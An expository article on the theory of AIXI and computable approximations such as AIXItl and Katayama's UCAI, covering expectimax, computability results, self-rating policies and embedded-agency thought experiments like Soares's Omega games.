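# How computable approximations of AIXI model themselves, and what exact self-simulation costs

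## AIXI and the places where an agent has to represent itself

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, one that tries to collect as much reward as possible in a world it does not know. Marcus Hutter introduced it in April 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and presented it again that December in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. AIXI combines sequential decision theory, which prescribes the best action for an agent that knows the probabilities of its world, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which predicts data from an unknown source. No computer can run AIXI, so theorists also study computable relatives such as Hutter's AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers.

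For an agent that plans ahead, the right action now can depend on what it will do later. AIXI's formula assumes that every later choice will be the best one. A computable approximation cannot rely on that assumption, because its later choices will come from a limited computation that may err. It therefore needs some representation of its own future behaviour, which takes computation.

### The cycle, the policy and its value

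In each cycle k, the agent emits an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. The history H is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, after any history. An environment ν gives the probability of each percept after any history and action. These probabilities may depend on the whole past, so the agent may never meet the same situation twice.

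*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent and environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, where the environment reads them, and the environment writes percepts on the other. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access. The environment can therefore affect the agent's computation only through the percepts.

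The value of a policy is the expected sum of its future rewards. If the agent looks h cycles ahead (h is the horizon), the last cycle that counts is m = k + h − 1, and the value is

V(π, ν | H) = Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ν(eₖ…eₘ | H, aₖ…aₘ)

The sum runs over all possible percept sequences eₖ…eₘ. π determines the actions along each sequence, and ν(…) is the probability of the sequence given those actions.

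### A mixture over all environments

AIXI does not know the true environment. In its place Hutter puts the universal mixture ξ, a weighted sum over every environment that a program can generate:

ξ(e₁…eₖ | a₁…aₖ) = Σ 2^(−l(q)), summed over all programs q that output e₁…eₖ when they read a₁…aₖ

Here l(q) is the length of program q in bits, so each additional bit halves a program's weight. AIXI learns only by dropping programs from the sum when their output contradicts the history.

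For any computable environment μ, let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes it. Hutter shows that the expected squared differences between the predictions of ξ and those of μ, summed over all cycles, stay below ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant. The predictions must therefore converge. This guarantee covers only the history that occurs, so ξ can stay wrong forever about actions the agent never tries.

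The weights also depend on the programming language (formally, on a universal Turing machine), and this choice matters a great deal for an acting agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes "dogmatic" priors, which give so much weight to environments that punish leaving a given policy that AIXI never leaves it, as long as the policy keeps earning some reward. With such a prior, AIXI can stick with a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, even though coin flips would get half right on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as maximizing expected reward averaged over all computable environments, but that average depends on the chosen weights.

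### Expectimax, by hand

AIXI chooses its action by expectimax, a calculation that alternates a maximum over the agent's actions with an average over percepts:

aₖ = argmax_aₖ Σ_eₖ max_aₖ₊₁ Σ_eₖ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(eₖ…eₘ | H, aₖ…aₘ)

Each Σ sums over the possible percepts of one cycle, and ξ supplies their probabilities. Each max picks the best action for a cycle, given everything that happened before it. The argmax at the front returns the best action rather than its value.

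In this example, an agent has two actions, left and right, and two possible percepts, reward 1 and reward 0. Its horizon is two cycles. Only two environments remain in the mixture, and their programs are equally long, so each has weight ½. In both, left gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. Right always gives a reward of 1 in the generous environment and 0 in the barren one.

The calculation starts with the last cycle:

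- If right has just paid 1, only the generous environment remains. Right is now worth 1 and left 0.6, so the maximum is 1.
- If right has just paid 0, only the barren environment remains. Right is worth 0 and left 0.6, so the maximum is 0.6.
- If the agent went left, it has learned nothing about right, whatever left paid. Right is worth 0.5 and left 0.6, so the maximum is again 0.6.

In the first cycle, going right has value ½ · (1 + 1) + ½ · (0 + 0.6) = 1.3, and going left has value 0.6 · (1 + 0.6) + 0.4 · (0 + 0.6) = 1.2. Expectimax chooses right, although right has a lower average reward in the first cycle, because the agent can use the result to choose its action in the second.

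That conclusion depends on how the agent chooses its second action. Suppose it will flip a fair coin. Going right first then yields 0.5 in the first cycle and, on average, ½ · 0.8 + ½ · 0.3 = 0.55 in the second, for a total of 1.05. Going left first yields 0.6 + 0.55 = 1.15. Going left is now better, even though the mixture and rewards are the same, because the agent won't use what it would learn from going right.

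Even a toy example with two actions and two percepts has 4^h branches over a horizon of h cycles, which is more than a trillion when h is 20.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

A large tree can be searched given enough time, but ξ can only be approximated from below. This can be done by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−l(q)) whenever a program q has produced the right percepts. Some programs compute for a long time before their next output and others compute forever without producing one. No general method tells them apart, so we never know how much of the sum is still missing.

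Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no algorithm can compute AIXI. Their proof uses an environment that simulates the agent. Suppose that AIXI were computable. Then some computable environment could run AIXI's own program alongside AIXI, giving reward 0 as long as the agent does what the program outputs and reward 1 in every cycle after the first departure. This environment has some weight w > 0 in ξ. As AIXI follows its program, it receives no reward and learns to expect none, so the value it assigns to its own policy falls below w. But departing would have a value of at least w, because the environment has predicted every percept correctly and so its weight cannot have fallen. Since AIXI always takes the action of highest value, it would have to depart from its own program, which is a contradiction.

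A function is limit-computable if some algorithm produces guesses that converge to the right answer, even if there is no known time by which they will have converged. Leike and Hutter report that AIXI is not limit-computable, but that ε-optimal versions, which achieve a value within ε of the best possible, are.

They trace the difficulty to two sources, one of which is ties between actions. If two actions have exactly the same value, either will do, but an algorithm that can only approximate those values may never establish that they are equal. An ε-optimal agent doesn't need to establish this, because it can take any action whose value is within ε of the best.

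The other source is the way Hutter originally defined value for an infinite horizon. Because some programs stop producing output, ξ contains worlds that end, and the original "iterative" definition counts only the rewards of histories that go on for ever. Leike and Hutter give an example. One action pays 1 and then the world ends, while the other pays a tiny amount and the world continues without further reward. The iterative definition prefers the tiny amount. A "recursive" definition, which counts every reward the agent actually receives, prefers the 1 and is also easier to compute. (Whether the missing probability really stands for an ending is open to dispute: Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with a chance of death.)

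The table gives the results for an infinite horizon with discounted rewards. Δ₃ and Δ₄ are levels above limit-computability. A function in Δ₃, for instance, is limit-computable only with an oracle for the halting problem.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that knows a computable environment | limit-computable | computable |
| AIXI, iterative value | within Δ₄; for some universal machines not limit-computable | within Δ₃; for some universal machines not limit-computable |
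| AIXI, recursive value | within Δ₃; not computable | limit-computable; for some universal machines not computable |

The unqualified statement that AIXI is not limit-computable is thus slightly stronger than the proof supports, since the proof covers only the iterative value and particular universal machines. For exact AIXI with the recursive value, the upper and lower bounds do not meet. In the journal version, *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2018), Leike and Hutter claim matching lower bounds only in most cases. The positive result is firmer because it holds for every universal machine, and ε may shrink towards zero over time. But it does not bound the running time, so an agent that must act by a deadline needs a different kind of limit.

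### An agent outside its world

In AIXI's expectimax formula, the agent's actions are free variables. The mixture ξ assigns probabilities to percepts given the actions, but not to the actions themselves, so AIXI has no hypothesis about itself as a thing in the world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call it a Cartesian dualist, whose policy stays fixed whatever happens in the environment. They repeat a common comparison to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating him. At the other extreme, they describe a model proposed by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the agent is only a set of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that so few assumptions leave a useful theory of intelligence.

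In AIXI, the maxima for later cycles take the place of a self-model. Taking each maximum amounts to assuming that the agent will choose the best action according to ξ, whatever has happened by then. This assumption is true for AIXI itself when the last cycle m is fixed, because in the next cycle AIXI will run the same calculation on a longer history and choose an action as good as the one it planned. If the horizon moves forward with every cycle, even AIXI can depart from its earlier plan, since it then counts rewards that the plan left out. For an agent that searches only part of the tree, or considers only some of the programs, the assumption is in general false, and the coin-flipping successor above shows how harmful the error can be.

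AIXI cannot find an exact model of itself among its hypotheses, because it is harder to compute than any of them. Every environment in its mixture is lower semicomputable, meaning that an algorithm can approach its probabilities from below. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that a history containing AIXI's actions comes from a process outside the hypothesis class, so realizability, the condition that the true process is among the hypotheses, fails for an AIXI-like agent that tries to predict actions and percepts together.

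### Three tasks and three objects

The need for a self-model arises in at least three places, and an agent can meet one of them without meeting the others.

To plan, an agent must predict its own later actions, or at least their results. The maxima in AIXI provide this prediction, which is needed even when the world contains no trace of the agent.

A world may also contain the agent's own computation, or a copy of it. A second agent may run the same program, or an opponent may run it to predict the agent's next move, as the environment does in Leike and Hutter's proof. The self-model then has to help predict percepts, because what the copy does affects the agent's observations and rewards. AIXI cannot model such a copy of itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing another AIXI is not lower semicomputable, so it falls outside the class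 of environments that AIXI considers. A computable agent avoids this problem because a copy of it is an ordinary program, but running the copy takes as much time as the agent itself has.

An agent may also have to evaluate changes to itself, such as new code, more memory, damage or a shutdown. To do this, it has to compare what it would do if unchanged with what it would do after the change. Expectimax cannot make this comparison because the formula still takes a maximum over actions in the next cycle after any event, however destructive. Damage that ruined the agent's reasoning would affect the calculation only through the percepts that followed.

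For each of these tasks, the agent can model its program, its policy, or its returns. Its program is the code that produces its actions. Its policy is the mapping from histories to actions, which many programs may share. Its returns are the sums of reward it will go on to collect, which many policies may share. In the toy problem, the program is the expectimax calculation, and the policy for the second cycle is to go right if going right has just produced a reward and left otherwise. The expected returns for that cycle are 0.8 after going right and 0.6 after going left. An agent that had these two numbers could add them to the first cycle's averages of 0.5 and 0.6 and choose the first action correctly, without knowing what it would do in the second cycle.

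An agent can represent itself by its program, its policy or its returns. Each contains less information than the one before and is enough for fewer tasks. Returns can be enough for planning. To predict a copy of itself, the agent needs at least its policy, because the copy's individual actions matter. It needs the program itself if the world responds to how long it computes, or if someone offers to rewrite a line of its code. In exact self-simulation, the agent runs its own program on the input it expects, to find out what it will do.

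## How AIXItl works and how its candidate programs rate themselves

To get a computable agent from AIXI, Hutter had to limit both the length and the running time of the programs it uses. His bounded mixture limits the programs that describe environments and keeps AIXI's expectimax. His other approach, AIXItl, limits the programs that choose actions and has no expectimax of its own. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come, and AIXItl takes the action from the program with the highest estimate.

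### A mixture with limits on length and time

Hutter first considers a computable substitute for the universal mixture ξ. It contains only environments whose programs have at most l bits and compute a probability in at most t steps:

ξ_tl(e₁…eₖ | a₁…aₖ) = Σ 2^(−l(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₖ | a₁…aₖ), summed over all environments ν of length at most l and time at most t

The agent uses ξ_tl in place of ξ and plans by expectimax as before. It can learn only environments that are easy to compute. Hutter thinks many function minimization and classification problems are easy enough. But in a game against a strong opponent, or in the chemistry of biomolecules, the environment's next response may take far more than t steps to compute.

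Let |Y| be the number of possible actions and |X| the number of possible percepts. With a horizon of h cycles, the agent has to search a tree with |Y|^h · |X|^h branches, and the mixture requires it to run up to 2^l programs for t steps each. Hutter gives the time for each cycle as

O(|Y|^h · |X|^h · 2^l · t)

where O(…) means "up to a constant factor". With 2 actions, 4 percepts, h = 5, l = 20 and t = 1,000, this comes to 32 · 1,024 · 1,048,576 · 1,000, or about 3.4 × 10¹³ steps. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need more than nine hours to choose one action, and every additional cycle of horizon would multiply that time by 8. The limits in this example are also very tight, since 20 bits cannot even store three letters of ordinary text.

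Hutter rejected the bounded mixture because it is only guaranteed to compete with very weak planners, not because of the factor 2^l, which AIXItl has too. He compares the mixture agent with agents that know one of the bounded environments and search the whole tree by brute force. Such a planner needs about |Y|^h · |X|^h · t steps, and the mixture agent needs 2^l times as many to match it. But Hutter points out that a brute-force chess player with a reasonable amount of time plays very poorly. If each side has about 30 legal moves, looking three moves ahead for both sides means searching 30⁶, or about 730 million, lines of play. Good chess programs search selectively and reuse earlier analysis. The bounded mixture cannot use such methods, because its time limit applies only to predicting the environment and its planning is always exhaustive.

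This objection does not apply to a predictor whose guesses have no effect on the sequence, because it has nothing to plan and needs a horizon of only one cycle. Hutter accepted time-limited mixtures for sequence prediction but reported that they fail for AIXI.

Exhaustive search has one advantage for an agent that must predict itself, which is that the later maxima in the agent's formula are the choices it will actually make, as in AIXI with a fixed last cycle. AIXItl does not search exhaustively, so it loses this assurance.

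### Programs that state their own value

AIXItl's candidate programs are policies rather than environments. Each is at most l bits long and has t steps per cycle for everything it does, including prediction and planning. It may use any method that fits within these limits. It can also keep intermediate results on its work tape from one cycle to the next, which Hutter considers essential for any AI system of practical interest.

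Ideally, AIXItl would run all these programs and follow the one with the highest value V(p, ξ | H), which is the expected reward under the universal mixture if program p chooses every action from now until the last cycle. This value is also uncomputable, so Hutter makes each program estimate its own. In every cycle, p reads the history and outputs an action and a number w, which is its claimed value.

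Without further conditions, a program could win simply by claiming a huge number. Hutter excludes such programs with a condition that he calls valid approximation:

VA(p) is true if and only if w ≤ V(p, ξ | H) in every cycle and after every possible history H

A valid program may underrate itself but never overrate itself. The condition is one-sided because V can be approached from below. Hutter assumes that rewards are never negative, so the value of p is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each environment program that fits the history. Each term is the weight of that environment program times the total reward p would collect in that environment. Adding up only some of the terms therefore gives a lower bound on the value of p.

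A simple valid program could contain the code of a single environment q that is 10 bits long and runs quickly. In each cycle, it checks whether q would have produced the percepts so far. If not, it claims 0. If so, it works out how it would fare against q until the last cycle. Suppose it would collect a total reward of 3. It then claims 3 · 2^(−10), or about 0.003. This cannot be too high, because it is only one term of the sum. (The number is so small because Hutter does not divide by the total weight of the environments that remain. The divisor would be the same for all programs in a given cycle, so it makes no difference to which claim is highest. The claims and values in the examples below are the figures after division.)

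Even this program needs a self-model, because it must determine its own future actions to calculate its reward against q. That is easy if it follows a fixed rule, such as always going left. It is harder if the program makes a new plan in every cycle, because in the next cycle it will have a longer history to process in the same t steps and may fail to find its current plan again. One solution is for the program to write its plan on its work tape and replace it only when it finds one with a higher guaranteed reward.

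Hutter uses the approximation from below to argue that valid programs can come as close as we like to the highest possible value. He describes a series of programs p₁, p₂, p₃, …, where pᵢ spends i steps approximating the highest value any policy could have, outputs the lower bound it has reached as its claimed value, and takes the corresponding action. As i grows, the claimed values approach the highest possible value. To be valid, however, pᵢ must also carry out the plan behind its claimed value, for instance by storing that plan. Otherwise the claimed value would be a bound on what an ideal agent could achieve from that point, which may be more than pᵢ will achieve.

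A candidate can base its claim on the high weight of a short program without running that program. The short programs that have most of the weight in ξ may be very slow, but if a proof shows that a longer, quicker program always has the same output, the candidate can run that one instead. Hutter gives the digits of π as an example of a task for which both kinds of program exist.

A program can also check its own ratings. In each cycle, it looks for a guarantee that its rating w is not too high, and it outputs a rating of 0 if it finds none. Hutter notes that VA(p) is then easy to prove, since the proof only has to verify that the program contains a correct check.

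### From proofs to an action

AIXItl's three parameters are the maximum program length l, the maximum time t per cycle, and the proof length l_P. Hutter's algorithm works as follows.

1. Before the first cycle, AIXItl generates every string of l_P bits and tests whether it is a proof of VA(p) for some program p. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof.
2. It discards every program longer than l bits.
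3. It sets a time limit for the rest. If a program has not produced a claim and an action within t steps of a cycle, AIXItl stops it, records a claim of 0 and fills in an arbitrary action.
4. In each cycle, it runs all remaining programs on the actual history. Every program continues from where it stopped in the previous cycle.
5. It finds the program with the highest claim and performs that program's action.
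6. It receives a percept, adds it to the history and returns to step 4.

The history in step 4 must include the actions AIXItl took, because a program may have proposed different ones. Hutter calls such programs inconsistent with the history. AIXItl keeps them because a program that lost in earlier cycles may be the best one later.

The toy problem, in which left pays 1 with probability 0.6 and right pays 1 either always or never, shows what the selection does. Suppose that AIXItl has to choose between these programs in the first cycle:

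| Program | Value | Claim | Can AIXItl admit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1.2 | 1.2 | yes |
| Always right | 1.0 | 1.0 | yes |
| Right, then right again after a reward and left otherwise | 1.3 | 1.1 | yes |
| Always right, with an inflated claim | 1.0 | 2.0 | no |

The last program violates VA, so no proof in a sound logic would admit it. Of the others, the program that always goes left has the highest claim, so AIXItl goes left. The program that tries right first would have earned more, but its claim of 1.1 is below its full value. AIXItl therefore selects programs for their ability to establish a high value as well as their ability to act.

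### What Theorem 14 guarantees

Hutter calls one program effectively more or equally intelligent than another if its claim is at least as high in every cycle and after every history. In this comparison, AIXItl's claim is that of whichever program it is following.

His Theorem 14 concerns any program p of length at most l and computation time at most t per cycle, for which a proof of VA(p) of length at most l_P exists. AIXItl is effectively more or equally intelligent than every such p. The theorem also bounds its costs:

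| Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|
| Length of AIXItl's own program | O(log(l · t · l_P)) |
| Setup time | O(l_P² · 2^(l_P)) |
| Time per cycle | O(2^l · t) |

The comparison follows from step 5, because the highest of a set of claims cannot be lower than any one of them. AIXItl's program is short because it stores a fixed procedure for generating and testing candidates, rather than the candidates themselves. It also stores the three numbers l, t and l_P, whose digit counts grow with their logarithms. The setup time comes from checking 2^(l_P) strings at up to l_P² steps each. (Hutter's original report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, has l_P where the later versions have l_P².) The time per cycle is the time needed to run up to 2^l programs for t steps each.

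With l = 20 and t = 1,000, as in the earlier example, a cycle takes about 10⁹ steps, or one second on the computer that would need nine hours for the bounded mixture. This comparison favors AIXItl, though, because each candidate has to fit its planning into 1,000 steps, while the bounded mixture allows 1,000 steps for a single prediction.

The setup takes far longer. A proof of VA(p) must mention p, so l_P must be larger than l, and Hutter expects it to be much larger. Even for l_P = 100, which is very short for a proof about a program's behaviour, the formula gives about 10³⁴ steps, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ years at a billion steps a second. Hutter acknowledges that for any reasonable number of cycles the setup takes much longer than all the cycles together, which limits how much the bound on the time per cycle matters in practice.

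Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, objects that AIXItl can never reduce the computation it needs, because its proof search is a fixed procedure that tries everything in turn and nothing AIXItl learns can speed it up. He estimates that such constant factors typically exceed 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Hutter does not dispute that the required computation is enormous. He suggests replacing blind enumeration with better theorem provers or genetic algorithms, but expects that removing the factor 2^l without losing universality would be very difficult. He also mentions his own method, which avoids the large multiplying factor but adds an even larger fixed amount of computation. Hutter himself says that AIXItl seems to have moved the problem of AI to a different level rather than solved it in practice.

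Hutter lists other limitations that faster computers would not remove. Theorem 14 covers only programs that can justify their actions with high claims. A program might quickly produce excellent actions but need unreasonably long to show that they are excellent. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain complexity, finding a good action can be completely separate from justifying it. But he concedes that the justification might not translate into a usable estimate of V. For example, a chess player may have good reasons for a move but be unable to derive from them a lower bound on expected reward over all environments in the mixture.

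Some valid programs also have no proof of validity, or only proofs longer than l_P. AIXItl excludes them, however well they would perform.

Finally, each program has to continue from wherever the others have left off. Hutter compares this to taking over a chess game from another player, whose strategy may be very hard to continue. A program can steer the environment into situations it specializes in, leaving other programs little chance of replacing it until the game is over. He expects no difficulty where the environment consists of independent episodes, since a better program can take over at the start of the next one.

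### Each program assumes that it stays in control

The value V(p, ξ | H) starts from the real history, including actions that other programs chose, but p determines every action from the present cycle on. A valid claim of 0.9 therefore means that p would earn at least 0.9 on average if AIXItl followed it until the last cycle. However, AIXItl compares the claims again in every cycle and may follow a different program each time.

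Each candidate has a partial self-model, in the form of a lower bound on its own returns. No part of the algorithm models the returns of AIXItl itself, which depend on the whole sequence of programs it will follow. AIXItl is not one of its own candidates, because it needs far more time per cycle than it allows them.

Hutter's definitions allow us to construct an example of what can go wrong as a result, though his account does not include one. Suppose that only two cycles remain and only one environment is left in the mixture. The first cycle gives no reward, whatever the agent does. In the second, program p would choose an action with a reward of 0.9, while its rival r would choose one with a reward of 0.2. In the first cycle, p rates itself at its full value of 0.9. In the second, it rates itself at only 0.1 because its estimate is much cruder, perhaps because the longer history leaves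 less time for the calculation.

| | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Value of p if it stays in control | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Claim of p | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value of r if it stays in control | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Claim of r | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AIXItl follows | p | r |
| Reward | 0 | 0.2 |

Neither program ever overrates itself, so both can satisfy VA. But AIXItl claims 0.9 in the first cycle and receives only 0.2. The claim was correct for p, which would have received 0.9 if run alone, but it was too high for AIXItl.

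This is compatible with Theorem 14. In both cycles AIXItl's claim is at least as high as p's, so AIXItl is effectively more or equally intelligent than p, even though it earns less than a quarter of the reward. In Hutter's rough summary of the theorem, AIXItl solves any AI problem that has a computable solution. This follows from comparing claims only if AIXItl's own claims are valid. In cases like this one they are not, so no sound logic could prove VA for AIXItl.

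The loss can be worse when p's first action makes sense only as part of its plan. In a chess game, p might sacrifice its queen because it has found a winning combination. If its claim drops on the next move, AIXItl may switch to a cautious program that has not found the combination and has to play on without the queen. Hutter raised a related concern about continuing another player's strategy, that a specialized program might be hard to displace in the middle of a game. Here AIXItl displaces p too easily, because p's claim has fallen even though its value is unchanged.

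The time limit can have a similar effect. AIXItl looks for a proof of VA(p) for the original program p and imposes the limit afterwards. A claim of 0.9 may be valid for p only because p would run a long calculation in the next cycle. If AIXItl cuts that calculation off, it replaces p's claim with 0 and p's action with an arbitrary one. The original claim is then too high even for the program AIXItl was following. Theorem 14 compares AIXItl only with programs that stay within the limit, but AIXItl can also follow programs that exceed it.

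Switching would be harmless if every program met a condition stronger than VA. Its claim could never exceed its expected reward in the current cycle plus its own expected claim in the next. In the last cycle, AIXItl's claim would then be at most its expected reward. In the cycle before, AIXItl's claim would be that of the program it follows, which is at most the expected reward plus that program's expected next claim. AIXItl might then switch, but only to a program whose claim is at least as high as the first program's. Repeating this step back to the present shows that AIXItl would never overrate itself. In the example, p breaks the stronger condition in the first cycle, because its claim of 0.9 exceeds the expected reward of 0 plus the next claim of 0.1. VA allows this because it compares each claim with the program's true value, not with its later claims.

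Larger limits on length, time and proofs also reduce the problem. For any program p that AIXItl follows, the claim is at most V(p, ξ | H), which is at most the highest value any policy could have. If the highest claim is always within ε of that maximum, the value of the action AIXItl takes is also within ε of the best action's value. Over a horizon of h cycles with a fixed end, AIXItl then loses at most h · ε in total, however often it switches. But this gives no assurance for any particular choice of l, t and l_P, because nobody can compute how close the highest claim is to the maximum.

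In December 2000, Hutter wrote that AIXItl converges to the behaviour of AIXI as l and t grow, but by 2003 he only expected this to happen "in some sense". He can reasonably be read as meaning that AIXItl achieves near-optimal value, since its choices need not settle on one action if two are equally good. Leike and Hutter later identified this difficulty with ties in AIXI itself.

### Katayama's variants without a length limit

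*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) proposes a different way to make AIXI computable. The resulting agents, called UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI), need no limit on program length and no time limit for each program.

UCAI avoids endless computations by representing environments in languages in which every program terminates, such as typed lambda calculi, instead of as Turing machines. These languages cannot express every computable function, but they can simulate a Turing machine with any given time limit. Katayama considers that sufficient because he sees no reason to require an environment to finish an unbounded computation within a single cycle.

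The sum over environments is still infinite. UCAI handles it with exact real arithmetic, which produces a number digit by digit and computes only as many digits as the task requires. Longer programs have less weight, so eventually the remaining programs together have too little weight to affect the decision. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, action a leads action b by 0.1 so far, and the programs not yet run have a total weight of 0.04. They could add at most 0.04 to the value of b, so UCAI can choose a without running them.

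This requires digits that never change once the agent has computed them, which isn't always possible in ordinary binary. When adding 0.01010… and 0.00101…, for example, we may never know whether the first digit after the point is 0 or 1, because a carry from far to the right could still change it. Katayama therefore allows −1 as a digit alongside 0 and 1. The agent can then settle on an early digit and use later ones to correct the number's value.

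His Theorem 1 states that, with such a language, an algorithm can compute the value of every action to any desired precision. Ties remain a problem, as in AIXI itself. Katayama solves this by changing the weight of each environment by a tiny random amount, for instance less than one part in 2⁶⁴, so that accidental ties have probability zero. According to his Theorem 2, UCAI's choice of action is computable with probability 1.

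These results do not make UCAI more powerful than AIXItl in every sense. Katayama describes AIXItl as limiting the length and running time of environment programs. That description fits Hutter's bounded mixture, which admits a smaller class of environments than UCAI does. But Hutter's final AIXItl selects among policies with proved claims, and Katayama does not compare UCAI with that algorithm. UCAI has no self-rating programs or proof search. It keeps the full expectimax tree, so Hutter's objection about brute-force chess players also applies to it.

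UCAI also has no bound on its running time. Katayama says the time saved by skipping long programs is unpredictable and depends on the history. He still expects UCAI to do better than AIXItl under a deadline, because it does not have to stop each environment program at a separate time limit and can often decide without running the longer programs. If the deadline arrives before UCAI has determined which action is best, it can choose at random among the top actions whose values agree in all digits computed so far.

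Such a deadline brings back the problem of self-prediction. An agent that runs out of time in some cycles has to pick an action at random, so it will not always make the choices assumed in its expectimax formula, which has no term for those cycles.

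## What goes wrong when the agent is missing from its own model

AIXItl can misjudge its own later choices even in a world that responds only to its actions. A physical machine also interacts with the world in ways other than its chosen actions. It emits heat while it computes, other agents may be able to read its memory, and damage can change what it does next. An agent that doesn't model itself as a machine can leave these effects out of its plans.

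### Two games against Omega

In 2014, Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, constructed two games in which AIXItl, running on a physical machine, earns less than a much simpler program.

The Precommitment game takes place in a simulated grid world where each robot carries a small computer with numbered registers. The agent controls a robot called Rob, whose cargo is worth $1. One cell to the right stands Omega, with cargo worth $100. After five steps, Rob scores the value of everything that robots hold in his home cell. Omega will trade cargoes only if it can see in advance that Rob will keep his side of the bargain. Simulating Rob's whole computer would take too much computation, so Omega inspects the first eight registers. They must contain a short program that waits, drops Rob's cargo and waits again. After that, any code may run.

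To win, Rob has to do the following:

1. Move right, into Omega's cell.
2. Wait, with the required program in his first eight registers, while Omega inspects them.
3. Drop his cargo as Omega drops its own.
4. Pick up the $100 cargo.
5. Return home.

A short program with these steps written into it wins every time, but AIXItl never wins, however large l and t are and however many rounds it plays. Its choices affect only the output register. The other registers hold its code and data, and none of its actions can replace them with the program Omega wants to see.

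Hutter's set-up assumes that the environment cannot access the agent's work tape. In the game, Omega reads that tape, so the percepts depend on which program produces the actions as well as on the actions. The winning program may be among AIXItl's candidates, but AIXItl would follow it only by performing its actions, and Omega would still find AIXItl's code in the registers.

Theorem 14 still holds here, because it compares claims about value under ξ, and every environment in ξ responds only to actions. AIXItl's predictions can also be accurate, since Omega never trades with it. But a looser reading of the theorem, that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the same limits on length and time, is false.

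In Soares's other game, HeatingUp, Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2 each | 1 each |
| Rob exploits | Rob 3, Omega 0 | 1 each |

Rob can exploit only after a long computation, which warms his computer. Omega can measure the temperature and defects if and only if the computer heats up. A program that cooperates without calculating earns 2. AIXItl runs all its candidate programs in every cycle, whatever it does afterwards, so its computer heats up and it earns 1. Hutter's framework limits computation but doesn't let the environment respond to it.

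### Are the games fair?

One commentator proposed running AIXItl inside an extra layer of software. The layer gives AIXItl the contents of the registers as its observation and treats AIXItl's action as a new program for the machine. The layer saves a backup of AIXItl, then installs and runs the new program. Every such program must terminate, cannot alter the backup and ends by reloading it, which restores AIXItl for the next cycle. This design could win the Precommitment game because Omega accepts any code after the trade.

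Soares had already considered connecting AIXItl's output to its source code. He objected that the result is no longer AIXItl, so Hutter's results do not apply to it, and that after the first change the machine might not even have a model of its environment. The backup answers much of this objection, because it restores AIXItl intact after each action. But the protection now comes from the layer, which AIXItl does not control. The commentator conceded that AIXItl would not understand that it might die, and that a nastier Omega could place demands on the backup as well.

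Other commentators thought that AIXI could learn about self-modification from experience. Its mixture includes worlds in which, after some event, its output stops mattering and a successor program controls the robot. If such a world had enough weight, AIXI could compare possible successors. The successor would have to be computable, though, so it could not be AIXI itself. The agent would also need the right hypothesis before its first modification, because a bad modification might leave it unable to try again. A guardian that prevents irreversible mistakes during training might help. Soares accepted that training might produce a variant of AIXItl that wins his game, but he did not find it obvious how to do this or whether it was possible.

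Critics also objected that the games test an agent's physical abilities and reveal little about its intelligence. An agent with no way to move right, for example, would fail any game that requires moving right. They added that people cannot rewrite their own brains or stop them from emitting heat. Soares replied that human limits are no reason to stop caring about a problem, and that an ideal agent should win at HeatingUp.

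The critics have a point, because AIXItl could not change its registers or suspend its candidates even if it knew everything about Omega. A self-model would help only if the agent also had an action that changes the machine. Soares's games do show that AIXItl is not the best program for every physical machine, which is an argument about the assumptions of Hutter's model. Soares still considers AIXI a useful model, but for work on self-modification he prefers models built for it, such as Orseau and Ring's embedded agents.

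*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth 2025) raises a similar objection to a later version of the heat game. An agent may take one prize from a box of ten. It could crack the box open and take them all, but only after a heavy computation, and a thermometer triggers the destruction of the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Wyeth considers this a weak example. An approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations will learn from experience which of them get the prizes destroyed. One without that control faces an unfair problem, though it can still learn to predict that it will heat up. AIXItl lacks that control because it runs the same loop in every cycle.

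### When the machine does something else

Wyeth's own example is stronger because the agent has a useful action available. Heat or radiation can disturb an agent's hardware and make it do something other than what it planned. In Wyeth's example, which Samuel Alexander suggested, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where some rooms have enough radiation to flip bits in its memory. AIXI would keep returning to such a room, each time planning to behave properly.

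Suppose the robot earns a reward of 5 per cycle outside the room. Inside, it earns 10 if it presses the right one of two buttons and 0 if it presses the wrong one, and radiation makes it press the wrong one in 80% of cycles. The room is then worth only 2 per cycle. But AIXI's history records the buttons the robot actually pressed, and pressing the right one has always brought a reward of 10, so the history contains no evidence against a plan to go in and press the right button. Expectimax therefore values the room at 10 per cycle, and the robot goes back in.

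This agent would decide differently if it predicted its own behaviour. If it expected to press the right button only one time in five, it would stay outside.

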